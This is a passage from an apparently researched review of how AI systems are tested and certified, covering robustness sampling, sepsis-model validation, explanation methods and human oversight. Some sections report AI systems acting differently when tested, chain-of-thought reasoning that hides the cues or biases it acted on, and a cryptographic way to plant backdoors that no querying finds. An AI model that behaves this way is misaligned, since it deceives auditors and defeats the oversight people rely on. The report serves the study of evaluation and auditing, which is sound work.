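| Rate below 1 in 1,000, with 95% confidence | 1 | Direct calculation | 4,700 |
| Rate known to within 1 percentage point, with 95% confidence | Any number | Hoeffding | 18,400 |
| Rate below 1 in a billion, with 99% confidence | 0 | Direct calculation | 4.6 billion |
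| Rate below 1 in a billion, with 99% confidence | 0 | Hoeffding | 2.3 × 10¹⁸ |

Levy and Perl recommend Hoeffding's inequality for planning how many tests the one-in-a-billion claim needs, but they do not calculate the number. The inequality requires 2.3 × 10¹⁸ queries, which would take about 73,000 years at a million queries a second. The direct calculation requires only 4.6 billion, which would take 77 minutes at that speed, provided the system never fails. Finding 4.6 billion independent cases with known answers is harder than running them. Thousands of frames from one video, or thousands of loans from one branch in one good year, are equivalent to far fewer independent tests.

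Aircraft makers use redundancy as well as testing to reach a failure rate of one in a billion. If two independent computers each fail once in 100,000 hours, a rate engineers can check by testing, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. But a carmaker cannot simply multiply the failure rates of two networks trained on the same data, because the networks tend to fail on the same unusual cases. For software, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in 1993 that nobody could measure rates as low as one in a billion by testing. DO-178, the standard that Levy and Perl praise for its safety record, controls how developers specify, write and trace the code.

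### A tolerable rate, fixed in advance

Levy and Perl want regulators to separate the value judgement from the measurement. Under their proposal, a public authority first sets the highest failure rate it will tolerate, ε, and the operating conditions, which they describe as a range of disturbances to the inputs. The developer then samples the system's behaviour and computes an upper limit on its true failure rate. The system passes if that limit is no higher than ε. Anyone with query access can repeat the test, and the developer must repeat it after a material update or a change in operating conditions.

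They compare the first stage to setting a speed limit, which accepts some accidents in return for mobility. This stage would set the level of acceptable risk that Article 9 of the AI Act leaves open. It seems the most useful part of the proposal, and it doesn't depend on any particular sampling method. For example, a financial supervisor could decide now that a lender may wrongly refuse at most 3% of creditworthy applicants. To measure that rate, however, the lender would have to approve some applicants it would normally refuse.

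Their worked example is an emergency braking system with a camera. The developer divides the disturbances into glare, lens damage and sensor noise, estimates how often each occurs (ωᵢ), and has to show that

Σᵢ ωᵢ · Pr[failure, given disturbance i] ≤ ε.

The example uses an ε of one in a billion per hour of operation but includes no measurements, so it illustrates what a certificate would look like without showing that any system could qualify for one. The sampling method estimates a failure rate per disturbed image rather than per hour, and a camera that takes 30 images a second takes 108,000 in an hour. To convert one rate into the other, the developer needs to know how errors in successive images are related and how many consecutive errors would cause the system to miss a pedestrian.

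### How RoMA estimates rare failures

The sampling method, RoMA, is meant to estimate a small failure rate without billions of tests. It takes one input that the network classifies correctly and makes, say, 1,000 copies, each randomly changed within a fixed limit. For each copy, it records the highest confidence that the network gives to any wrong answer. A copy counts as a failure if this confidence exceeds a threshold such as 60%. Errors made with lower confidence do not count, on the assumption that the system would warn its operator about them.

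RoMA then fits a bell curve to the recorded numbers and calculates how much of the curve lies above the threshold. In one example from Levy and Katz, the average was 0.499 and the standard deviation 0.059. The threshold of 0.6 is about 1.7 standard deviations above the average, so roughly 4% of random changes cause a failure. The example used 10,000 copies, so about 400 should have failed, and counting them would have given a good estimate without the curve.

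The curve becomes useful when failures are too rare to count. In a second example, the threshold was about 3.7 standard deviations away, which corresponds to one or two failures in 10,000. Such estimates depend on the shape of the curve where there are almost no observations. Suppose one change in 100,000 hits a flaw and produces a confident wrong answer, while all other changes give scores that follow a bell curve with the threshold six standard deviations away. A sample of 1,000 misses the flaw 99% of the time. The fitted curve then gives a failure rate of one in a billion, but the true rate is 10,000 times higher. Levy and Perl acknowledge that sampling can miss a narrow flaw and lead to an unsafe system being certified.

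The scores also don't usually follow a bell curve. Levy and Katz tested an image classifier on 10,000 small photographs and found that the scores passed a normality test for fewer than 13% of the photographs. RoMA therefore applies a Box-Cox transformation, which stretches or compresses the scale by raising each score to a chosen power, and tests again. If the transformed scores also fail, RoMA reports no result. In two of their experiments, it gave a result for 82% and 90% of the photographs. A normality test on 1,000 scores has little power to detect a departure from the curve that affects one score in 100,000, although Levy and Katz regard the test as a guarantee that the results are sound.

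*Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025) compared RoMA's estimates of the share of permitted inputs that fail with exact counts. The two never differed by more than one percentage point for the six small artificial networks on which the exact method finished. But failure rates in those networks ranged from 10.6% to 95.4%, so ordinary counting would have worked there too. In the experiments that Levy and Perl cite, all five runs on the 300-unit ACAS Xu networks hit the 24-hour limit, so nobody knows how accurate RoMA's estimates for those networks are. Levy and Perl nevertheless write as though exact counts were feasible for them.

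The same researchers tested two versions of a language model that labels film reviews as positive or negative. When they replaced single letters to imitate typing errors, the scores were not normally distributed, even after the transformation. RoMA's estimates of 94.44% and 93.94% unchanged answers were still close to the true shares of 94.61% and 93.84%, which the researchers found by trying every replacement. This is encouraging, but failures at a rate of about 6% are again common enough to count. When scores are not normal, Levy and Perl suggest either trying every input or narrowing the range of disturbances until the scores are normal. Narrowing the range weakens their first stage, because the conditions the certificate covers would then depend partly on the method. They do, however, want developers to state which conditions are left out.

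Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023), in *gRoMA*, estimate robustness for a whole category by averaging RoMA's estimates over 100 images of each kind, and use Hoeffding's inequality to bound the error. They report robustness between 99.5% and 99.9%, with an error margin of 5 percentage points, which is too wide to support a claim about one failure in a billion. Even that margin depends on treating all estimates as lying within five standard deviations, which they justify by again assuming normality. Without that restriction, individual estimates can fall anywhere from 0 to 100%, and the inequality gives no useful bound from only 100 images.

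A more basic limitation is that these tools start only from cases the network gets right. The image classifier in the gRoMA experiment was wrong on 6.3% of its ordinary test photographs, and those errors do not lower its robustness score. A braking system could be certified for pedestrians even if it misses some of them in perfect weather. RoMA would give the lender a useful measure of how often small random changes to a file flip a correct decision, but it would not detect that our applicant was refused because of a namesake's unpaid debt.

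### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses test results to give a set of answers for each new case instead of a single answer. The set contains the right answer with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The method works with any network and doesn't assume a normal distribution.

Suppose the lender sets aside 99 past borrowers whose outcomes it knows. For each of them it computes a "surprise", which is 1 minus the probability that the network gave to what happened. A borrower with a score of 0.95 has a surprise of 0.05 if he repaid and 0.95 if he defaulted. The lender sorts the 99 surprises and takes the 90th smallest, q. For a new applicant, it keeps every outcome whose surprise would be no more than q. If she comes from the same population as the 99, her surprise is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so

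Pr[her true outcome is in the set] ≥ 90/100.

Suppose q is 0.70. Our applicant scored 0.74, so "repays" has a surprise of 0.26 and stays in her set, while "defaults" has a surprise of 0.74 and drops out. The 90% is an average over applicants, not her own chance of repaying, which the network estimates at 74%. It would still hold if the sets were always right for nine-tenths of people and always wrong for the remaining tenth, who might all be self-employed.

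The lender can calibrate separately for the self-employed, or for any other group that it names in advance and has enough data on. It cannot extend the guarantee to each individual without further assumptions. If incomes and debts vary continuously, the 99 borrowers almost certainly include nobody exactly like our applicant, so the lender cannot rule out that people exactly like her behave differently from people with similar incomes and debts. Vladimir Vovk, and later Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues, proved that a method that guaranteed 90% for every individual in every possible population would have to give uselessly wide ranges when predicting an amount, such as the loss on a loan.

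The guarantee also fails for our applicant because the 99 borrowers all got loans and she belongs to the group the lender refuses.

### Changed conditions and changed wording

All these calculations assume that the cases in use come from the same distribution as the tests. Let γ be the largest amount by which the probability of any event differs between testing and use. If the failure rate was at most ε in testing, then in use

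Pr[failure] ≤ ε + γ.

If 3,000 tests without a failure support a limit of ε = 0.1%, a distribution shift of γ = 5% raises that limit to 5.1%, so even a small shift can remove most of the guarantee. The true failure rate may be far lower, since the new cases might be easy. But the lower the certified rate, the more it depends on the assumption that conditions stay the same.

Stanovsky and colleagues measured how much small changes in the wording or format of a prompt affect whether models refuse harmful requests. They took 160 requests from an established safety benchmark, ten in each of 16 categories, and placed each in 20 differently worded or formatted instructions without changing the request itself. Another language model judged whether 11 models of at most 70 billion parameters refused properly. For most models, the refusal score differed by at least 5 percentage points between the best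 and worst wording, and for Mixtral 8x7B by about 20. Some models refused a request in one format but complied when only a few characters around it changed.

They conclude that approval based on benchmarks "will falsely certify unsafe systems". Their experiment supports a narrower conclusion. The gap between the best and worst of 20 wordings is bound to be larger than a typical gap, and a median of 11 of the 45 pairs of wordings they compared statistically differed significantly. A benchmark with one fixed wording measures the refusal rate for that wording, and a tester who wants a rate for ordinary use can draw the wordings at random too. That requires knowing how people will phrase their requests, which depends on the operating conditions rather than the network. But if answering even a few requests would be catastrophic, the average over wordings is the wrong measure, because a determined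 user will keep rephrasing until a wording works.

For high-risk uses, Stanovsky and colleagues prefer human oversight with audits of real outputs to benchmark-based approval. Perl, who worked on that paper, later proposed with Levy to keep approval before release but replace the benchmark with a stated failure rate and range of disturbances. This improves on a benchmark score alone, but someone still has to identify the right disturbances in advance.

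### Flaws that queries miss

RoMA excludes attackers by design and treats failures as random malfunctions. That assumption is reasonable for a scratched lens, but not for a loan applicant who has learned which combination of answers gets approved.

Someone with access to the training could also plant a weakness to exploit later. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a trainer can hide a flaw that no feasible amount of querying will find. Roughly, the trainer adds a check for a secret digital signature in the fine detail of the input. Inputs with a valid signature get whatever answer the trainer wants, and all others get the normal one. To find a signed input without the secret key, an auditor would have to forge a signature. A photograph has plenty of room for such a signature, though a loan form with a few dozen fields has little.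 The flaw leaves the failure rate on ordinary inputs practically unchanged, so a statistical certificate of that rate could be correct even for a sabotaged network. Auditors therefore need other safeguards against sabotage, such as controlling who trains the model and replaying the training.

A system may also behave differently when somebody tests it. In 2015, American regulators announced that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that detected the laboratory emissions test and turned the emissions controls fully on only while it lasted. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. A lender could similarly route an auditor's queries to a network that approves more applicants. A language model could behave differently in tests without anyone deliberately programming it to. Joe Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that leading models could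 often distinguish test conversations from real ones. This makes their test results harder to trust, although it doesn't prove that they behave better in tests. An auditor can avoid much of the problem by drawing cases from live decisions, at least if the operator does not control which ones she sees.

### The sepsis model that hospitals bought

A test can go wrong without an attacker or a neural network, as one medical model shows. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. Epic Systems, an American hospital software company, released a model in 2018 that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals used it. The model was a logistic regression, similar to the lender's simple scorecard, but the company kept it proprietary.

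Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's model on the records of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals. These patients had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays (7%). The model produced a score every 15 minutes. The researchers measured its accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The researchers found an AUC of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

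At the alert level studied, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%). It missed 1,709 sepsis cases (67%). Only about 12% of the patients with alerts went on to develop sepsis, so staff would have had to examine eight patients to find one case of sepsis. The alerts identified 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated in time, or 7% of all sepsis cases.

The gap came mainly from the specification. Epic's developers had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. A model trained on those labels learns to predict when doctors will suspect sepsis, and is scored as correct on cases they have already spotted. Karandeep Singh, who worked on the study, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides defined the onset differently. A later Michigan study supports this explanation. Becker's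 Hospital Review's *Accuracy of Epic’s sepsis model faces scrutiny* reports that accuracy fell to 62% when the researchers used only data from before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% when they used only data from before a blood culture was ordered.

According to Pew's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*, Epic argued against the 2021 findings that the researchers had not calibrated the model to their own patients, had used a different definition of sepsis, and had failed to mention two other published studies. The first objection implies that no single accuracy figure can apply to all hospitals, because the model needs calibrating for each one. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests of this model with AUCs ranging from 0.47 (slightly worse than guessing)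 to 0.83.

In 2022 Epic released a second version, a more complex model that each hospital can tune on its own past patients. *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the company also adopted Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition that did not exist when it built the first version. Epic said it had begun the work in February 2021, four months before the 2021 study appeared, according to a copy of the same news report in the AI Incident Database's *Report 3012*. If so, the study's publication did not prompt the work.

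### Measuring a system in use

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed the second version of Epic's sepsis model at four American health systems from the day each one switched it on. The study covered 227,091 hospital visits, 7,401 of them with sepsis. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, which this time largely confirmed the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported to the researchers. The new model was better than the old one at every site.

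The results still differed a lot between sites. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one hospital would have to set the alert level at a score of 14 and another at 37. At those levels, 13% to 26% of alerts were correct. Without a blood count, the model also gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that time from the accuracy figures. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site.

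Even at a single site, the figures depend on what counts as a test. At Michigan, 13% of alerts were correct when the test was whether the patient developed sepsis at any point after the first alert. When every 15-minute score was tested against the next four hours, the figure was 2%, or 69 alerts for each correct one. A hospital needs the first figure if it wants to put patients on a watch list and the second if it wants to interrupt a nurse.

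A system in use is hard to evaluate because it affects the outcomes used to judge it. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a blood culture and antibiotics, and the study's definition of sepsis relies partly on those orders, so an alert can increase the chance that a patient is counted as having sepsis. The recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the switch, which suggests that this effect was small. However, all four sites had already used the old model and could not safely turn off alerts for comparison. The study was also not designed to test whether the alerts saved lives.

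The lender never sees whether refused applicants would have repaid. It could find out by approving a small random sample of them, though some would default. If it checks its figures monthly and each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 46%, so it needs a stricter threshold for each check. Repayment data also arrive months late, so before it can show that its network has stopped working, the lender will have kept using the network to approve and refuse people for most of a year.

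## Experiments on explanations and human review

A loan officer who overrides a bad score, or an applicant who contests it, can correct a mistake long before repayment data would reveal it. Both usually rely on an explanation of the score. Experiments can test whether the explanation accurately describes how the network produced the score, which requires only a computer. They can also test whether it helps someone decide or object, which needs human participants. An explanation may pass one test and fail the other. A formula with 2,000 terms could describe a score exactly but be useless to a loan officer. A clear sentence about missed payments could persuade her even if the network never used them.

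### Explanations that ignore the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues devised two tests for saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly led an image classifier to its answer. In the first, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers, working back from the output to the input, and recomputed the map at each stage. In the second, they trained another network on the same images with shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, and compared the two networks' maps. A map that stays the same after either change cannot explain what the network learned.

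Plain gradients, which measure how much the score responds to a small change in each pixel, passed, as did GradCAM, which works similarly from a late layer of the network. Guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed. Their maps hardly changed when every weight was random, and they looked like the output of an edge detector, which outlines objects without any training. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. A bird was still recognisable in the map of a partly randomised network, but the signs of the attributions no longer matched the originals. Someone judging by eye might have accepted that map, but a lender needs the sign to know whether a feature counted for or against the applicant.

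Later work made the tests look less decisive. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task. When each image contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation passed too. The tests still catch weak methods. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of the VGG16 photo classifier and found that SplitLRP maps kept almost the same ranking of pixels. *GeoXplain* (2026) reports that attributions for Aurora, a weather-forecasting model, passed. After full randomisation, the new maps resembled the originals no more than spatial noise did.

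Both *GeoXplain* and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a checklist for reporting attributions, treat passing as necessary but not sufficient. A method that got the size of every attribution right but the sign wrong would pass both tests. The checklist also describes a more demanding test, the insertion curve. For our lender, the tester would start from an average file, enter the applicant's values in order of importance, and watch how fast the score moves to her 0.74. However, some of the intermediate files may describe impossible people, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years in the same job, and nobody knows how the network should score them.

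### Methods that disagree

Explanation methods can give different reasons for the same AI decision. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared six popular methods on four data sets and eight models, and found that they often disagreed. Of the practitioners interviewed for the study, 84% had encountered such disagreements in their daily work, and they had no principled way to resolve them.

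The methods disagree partly because they measure different things. Suppose a network adds 0.20 to the score of anyone who has both a good income and a good payment history, and subtracts 0.05 for high debt. An applicant has a poor income, a poor payment history and high debt, and the lender compares her with someone who has a good income, a good payment history and low debt.

| Method | Income | Payment history | Debt |
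|---|---|---|---|
| Improve one of her features at a time and note what she gains | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Worsen one of the other person's features at a time and note what he loses | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Shapley values (amount by which each feature lowers her score) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Every figure in the table is correct. The first method ranks debt as the principal reason because no other single improvement would help her, but the other two rank it last. A lender could therefore choose the method whose reasons it prefers, unless somebody specifies the method in advance.

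*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training networks so that explanation methods agree more, and treats the amount of disagreement as something the developer can adjust. Agreement would spare the lender from choosing between conflicting explanations, but it is weak evidence that the explanations are correct, because two methods that both ignore the network's weights could agree perfectly.

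### Stated reasoning and hidden cues

A lender might instead ask a language model to assess applications. Many such models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. To test whether this text mentions what influenced the answer, researchers add a cue to the question. If the answer changes to the one the cue suggests, they check whether the reasoning mentions the cue.

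In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a cue and then with each of six kinds of cue pointing to a wrong answer. The models switched to the wrong answer in 10,276 cases with a written cue. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged that the reasoning acknowledged the cue in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained little of the difference. An earlier study reported 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young found a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, probably in part because his cues were more explicit.

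The overall rate also depends on the judge. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young scored the same cases with keyword rules backed by three other language models, and the rate rose to 82.6%. With the keyword rules alone, it was 74.4%.

| Cue | Cases | Acknowledged, by keywords and three models | Acknowledged, by Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
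| A professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Hidden data tags give this answer | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| A leaked answer key gives this answer | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |

A keyword rule counts any mention of the professor. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning relied on the professor's opinion, so it often rejected passing mentions. The two methods also ranked the models differently. Qwen3.5-27B came first under one and seventh under the other. A supplier could therefore advertise "98.9% faithful reasoning" based on a real result, even though the same model scores 68.3% with a stricter judge.

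Even when models acknowledge the cue, users may not see that they did. By a rough keyword count, 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the cue, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. A lender that keeps only the final answer would discard most of this evidence.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming the cue that prompted a change of answer. In one example, a model first reasons that a coin cannot travel along a sea of mercury. Told that a professor thinks otherwise, the model writes a new argument about how easily mercury flows and concludes that the coin can. The new argument may really have led to the new answer, but a reader who wants to know why the answer changed also needs to know about the professor's opinion. An auditor checking for discrimination likewise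 needs to know what influenced a decision.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, ran the test closest to the lender's case. They gave seven language models 2,500 invented loan applications, each in two versions that differed in one respect, such as the applicant's sex or the formality of the writing. They flagged a factor if it shifted approvals significantly and the reasoning cited it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision flipped. Five models favoured women, by 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points, and two favoured formal writing, by 3.3 and 4.4 points. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 points more often, and its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the flipped decisions. In one pair of otherwise identical applications, it called the same debt-to-income ratio a decisive problem in one and acceptable in the other.

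These effects are small, and the method finds only factors that a person or another language model has proposed for testing. But it compares decisions directly and needs no access to the weights. For a claim that religion does not affect lending decisions, it gives much better evidence than reading the stated reasons.

### Changing features inside the network

Researchers can also intervene in the network itself. A single unit in a language model usually responds to many unrelated concepts, so researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to express the units' activity as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept. Researchers can then turn a feature up or down and see how the output changes.

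In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data built from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic of two versions, the autoencoders reproduced 71% of the variation in the data, but three of the four designs found only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the fourth found 43%. The researchers then used real language models to compare ordinary autoencoders with restricted versions, in which they froze a key part at random values or kept it close to them. The restricted versions scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary ones. On making targeted changes to the model's answers, the restricted versions scored 0.73 and the ordinary ones 0.72.

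One of the restricted versions still leaves a lot of room for learning, because it lets each feature's direction turn by up to 37 degrees from its random starting point in a space of 2,304 dimensions. Even so, the near-equal scores show that good scores on these benchmarks are not enough to show that an autoencoder has found the concepts a network uses. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They found that autoencoders often got similar scores on trained language models and on models with random weights, which have learned no concepts.

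Simpler tools have often matched or beaten sparse autoencoders. *AxBench* (2025) tested ways to make a model include a chosen concept in its answers, and simple baselines, including asking for the concept in the prompt, beat sparse autoencoders. *Position* (2025) argues for using autoencoders to discover unknown concepts but acknowledges that logistic regression and prompting detect known concepts better. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly rebut the *AxBench* result. When they used human-labelled posts from online forums to help choose and name features, steering improved and came close to a standard form of fine-tuning, but it still did not match prompting.

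Interventions can be more informative when they target a specific decision. Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks reported in 2025 that language models screening job applicants favoured some groups by up to 12 percentage points. When they neutralised the directions inside the models that tracked race and sex, the gap usually fell below one point. This is good evidence that those directions carried the bias in those tests, though it doesn't rule out other routes. The lender can check the benefit by comparing approvals before and after the change, without knowing how the network works internally.

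Turning a feature up can show that it is able to change the output, but not that the network relies on it in ordinary cases, because the researcher may push the feature to values it never normally takes. Turning a feature off and seeing no change is also inconclusive, as in the earlier example of the two duplicate units.

### Whether explanations help people

In experiments with 3,800 participants, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to predict apartment prices in New York with the help of a model. Some saw how the model worked and others saw only its predictions. Those who saw how a simple model worked were better at predicting its estimates. But people who saw a model's workings were worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information.

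Professionals also struggle to spot a bad model from its explanations. In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published an experiment in which 457 American clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and X-rays. On their own, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. A good model's predictions raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with explanations. A deliberately biased model's predictions lowered it by 11.3 points. Explanations could have revealed the bias, because they highlighted the irrelevant parts of the X-ray that the model relied on, but accuracy still fell by 9.1 points when clinicians saw them. The difference of about two points between the results with and without explanations could easily be due to chance.

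Explanations can help if they make an answer easier to check than to work out. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found this in 2023 in five studies with 731 people, who solved mazes with an AI's advice. People accepted wrong answers less often as the mazes got harder and the explanations got clearer. In a maze, anyone can follow the proposed route and see whether it reaches the exit. A loan officer can't check "payment history lowered the score by 0.06" this way, though she could check that the missed payment belongs to the right customer.

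Another approach changes when people see the advice. In a 2021 study with 199 participants, Zana Buçinca and colleagues showed that people accepted fewer wrong recommendations if the design made them think first, for instance by having them commit to their own answer before seeing the AI's. Participants gave the most effective designs the lowest ratings, so user satisfaction surveys are a poor way for the lender to choose an explanation screen.

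There is less evidence about applicants. Jakob Schoeffer and colleagues found in 2022 that the amount of information people got about an automated loan decision affected how fair they judged the process to be, but this doesn't show whether they could find a mistake. When the US Federal Trade Commission had 1,001 consumers go through their credit reports with an expert's help, 26% identified at least one potentially important error, and about 13% saw a credit score change after disputing one. An applicant who has only a notice citing "insufficient income" has much less to go on, and direct tests of what applicants can detect from such a notice seem to be rare.

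Ulrike Kuhl and colleagues used a game to test whether explanations help people choose an effective step. Players picked plants to feed a herd of aliens, and those who also learned which similar choice would have worked better did better in later rounds than those who did not. The result supports counterfactual explanations in a setting where anyone can act on them immediately, without spending money or effort. People accept real advice less readily. In 2024, Tomu Tominaga and colleagues asked 362 people about suggested ways to reverse an AI's decision, and found that acceptance did not depend on how small the change was. Most recourse software looks for the smallest change, so it may be optimising for something applicants care little about.

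### Professionals who review recommendations

Article 14 of the AI Act and Stanovsky and colleagues both rely on human review for high-risk uses, but review helps only if the reviewer does more than automatically approve the system's output. The largest direct test of such review in lending and hiring comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. Some received recommendations from a "fair" system and others from a generic system that discriminated. The European Commission reports that volunteers from the sample took part in interviews and workshops after the experiment.

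The professionals were equally likely to follow either system, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination by the generic one. The fair system reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. An earlier summary by the EU Policy Lab (2024), the centre's policy-design team, instead emphasised that overseers largely ignored the advice. The two accounts are compatible. If people accept or ignore recommendations regardless of quality, review reduces the effect of a system's bias but does not remove it. Suppose a system recommends women 10 percentage points less often than equally good men, and officers follow it in 60% of cases and decide fairly in the rest. The final gap is then 6 points. Officers who ignore the advice may also add biases of their own, as the limited effect of the fair system suggests.

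Some experiments do not find automation bias, and it is not the only danger. *Human-AI Interactions in Public-Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2021) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants did not follow an algorithm more readily than a human expert. In the second experiment, members of the public followed advice more often when it matched a stereotype about the person concerned, but the civil servants in the third did not. The civil servants took part shortly after a scandal over a discriminatory algorithm in the childcare benefits system, which the researchers think had made them more alert. If so, they might have behaved differently before the scandal.

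Letting people adjust a recommendation can also make decisions worse. Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024) describes an experiment by Marina Chugunova and Daniela Sele in which participants were more willing to use an algorithm if they could change its predictions. Their changes reduced accuracy overall, and participants were least likely to intervene when the prediction was furthest off.

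*On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) shows, with a mathematical model and a laboratory experiment, that a biased reviewer can reverse the effect of a fairness measure. Suppose a loan officer wrongly believes that women repay less often than men with the same file. She may mark every woman down if the score leaves out sex, but she has less reason to if she knows the score already takes it into account. Removing sex from the inputs could therefore widen the gap between men and women in the final decisions, even though it makes the network look more neutral.

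Walter (2023) concludes in a policy brief for the German economic research institute ZEW that operators should test human oversight like any other safeguard, and should not rely on it where tests show that it fails. The Act does not require this, but a lender could run such a test with its own officers and screens.

### What the experiments leave open

Participants in most of these studies were paid to judge invented cases, and nobody lost a loan or a job through their mistakes. Some may have hurried, and others may have taken more care than usual because they knew researchers were watching. A single session also cannot reproduce the working conditions of a loan officer, who handles hundreds of files a month, learns roughly how often the score is wrong, and may have a manager who questions every override.

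Experimenters also plant more errors than officers would meet in practice, because a realistic error rate would require too many files. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 50% in the share of wrong scores that officers catch, an experiment needs nearly 400 wrong scores in each group. If the network misjudges 2% of applicants, each group needs about 20,000 files. People who meet an error in every fourth file probably stay more alert than people who meet one in fifty.

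Field studies avoid some of these problems but tend to lack random assignment. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compares gender bias in AI, human and combined recruiting in live use at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Jobindex recruiters decide whether to look at the AI's recommendations, so the vacancies for which they look at them may differ from the rest.

Results about particular models go out of date quickly. All seven language models in the loan experiment date from 2025, and a supplier may replace one without telling the lender. Findings about people probably last longer, although people could change how much they rely on a model if it becomes more accurate or more persuasive.

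### When a measure could count as evidence

A measure of explanation quality can support a claim of compliance only if it tests what the relevant rule requires. For a Regulation B notice, it has to test whether the stated reasons are true. For Article 13 of the AI Act, the test also has to involve people like the lender's officers.

A measure of truth also needs a known error rate. Testers can find it by planting cases where they know the answer:

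Pr[the explanation passes, given that it is false] ≤ α,

where α is a tolerated rate fixed in advance. Explanations taken from a randomised network should fail, and so should true ones with two features swapped. Arcuschin and colleagues did something like this for their method. They instructed a model to favour certain applicants, secretly in 40 cases and openly in another 40. The method found 34 of the 40 secret biases and raised no false alarm on the open ones. Scores for stated reasoning do not meet this standard yet, because they depend so heavily on the judge. A lender that reports one should at least name the judge beforehand and give the result under a second.

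To judge whether explanations are useful, the lender has to count overrides of correct scores as well as overrides of wrong ones. Suppose explanations raise the share of wrong scores that officers catch from 40% to 50%. If 2% of scores are wrong, officers correct two more decisions per 1,000 files. But if the explanations also lead officers to override one more in every hundred correct scores, they introduce almost ten new errors. The explanations would still look successful in a study that reported only the errors caught.

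The lender can rerun the computer checks after every retraining with little effort. A trial with officers takes months, so the lender needs to decide in advance how large a change to the network, the explanation method or the officers' screen would require a new trial.

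## Court cases, audits and trials of systems in use

Most experiments on human review used invented loans and jobs. Court cases, audits and live trials involve people who could have lost real loans or jobs. This evidence shows how much people can find out about a decision when they object to it.

### When a score counts as a decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplies banks and landlords with scores that estimate how likely people are to pay. The leading case on these scores is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), decided by the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU). A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held and to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but it withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that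 its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection authority in Hesse rejected her complaint, and a court in Wiesbaden asked the CJEU whether producing the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR.

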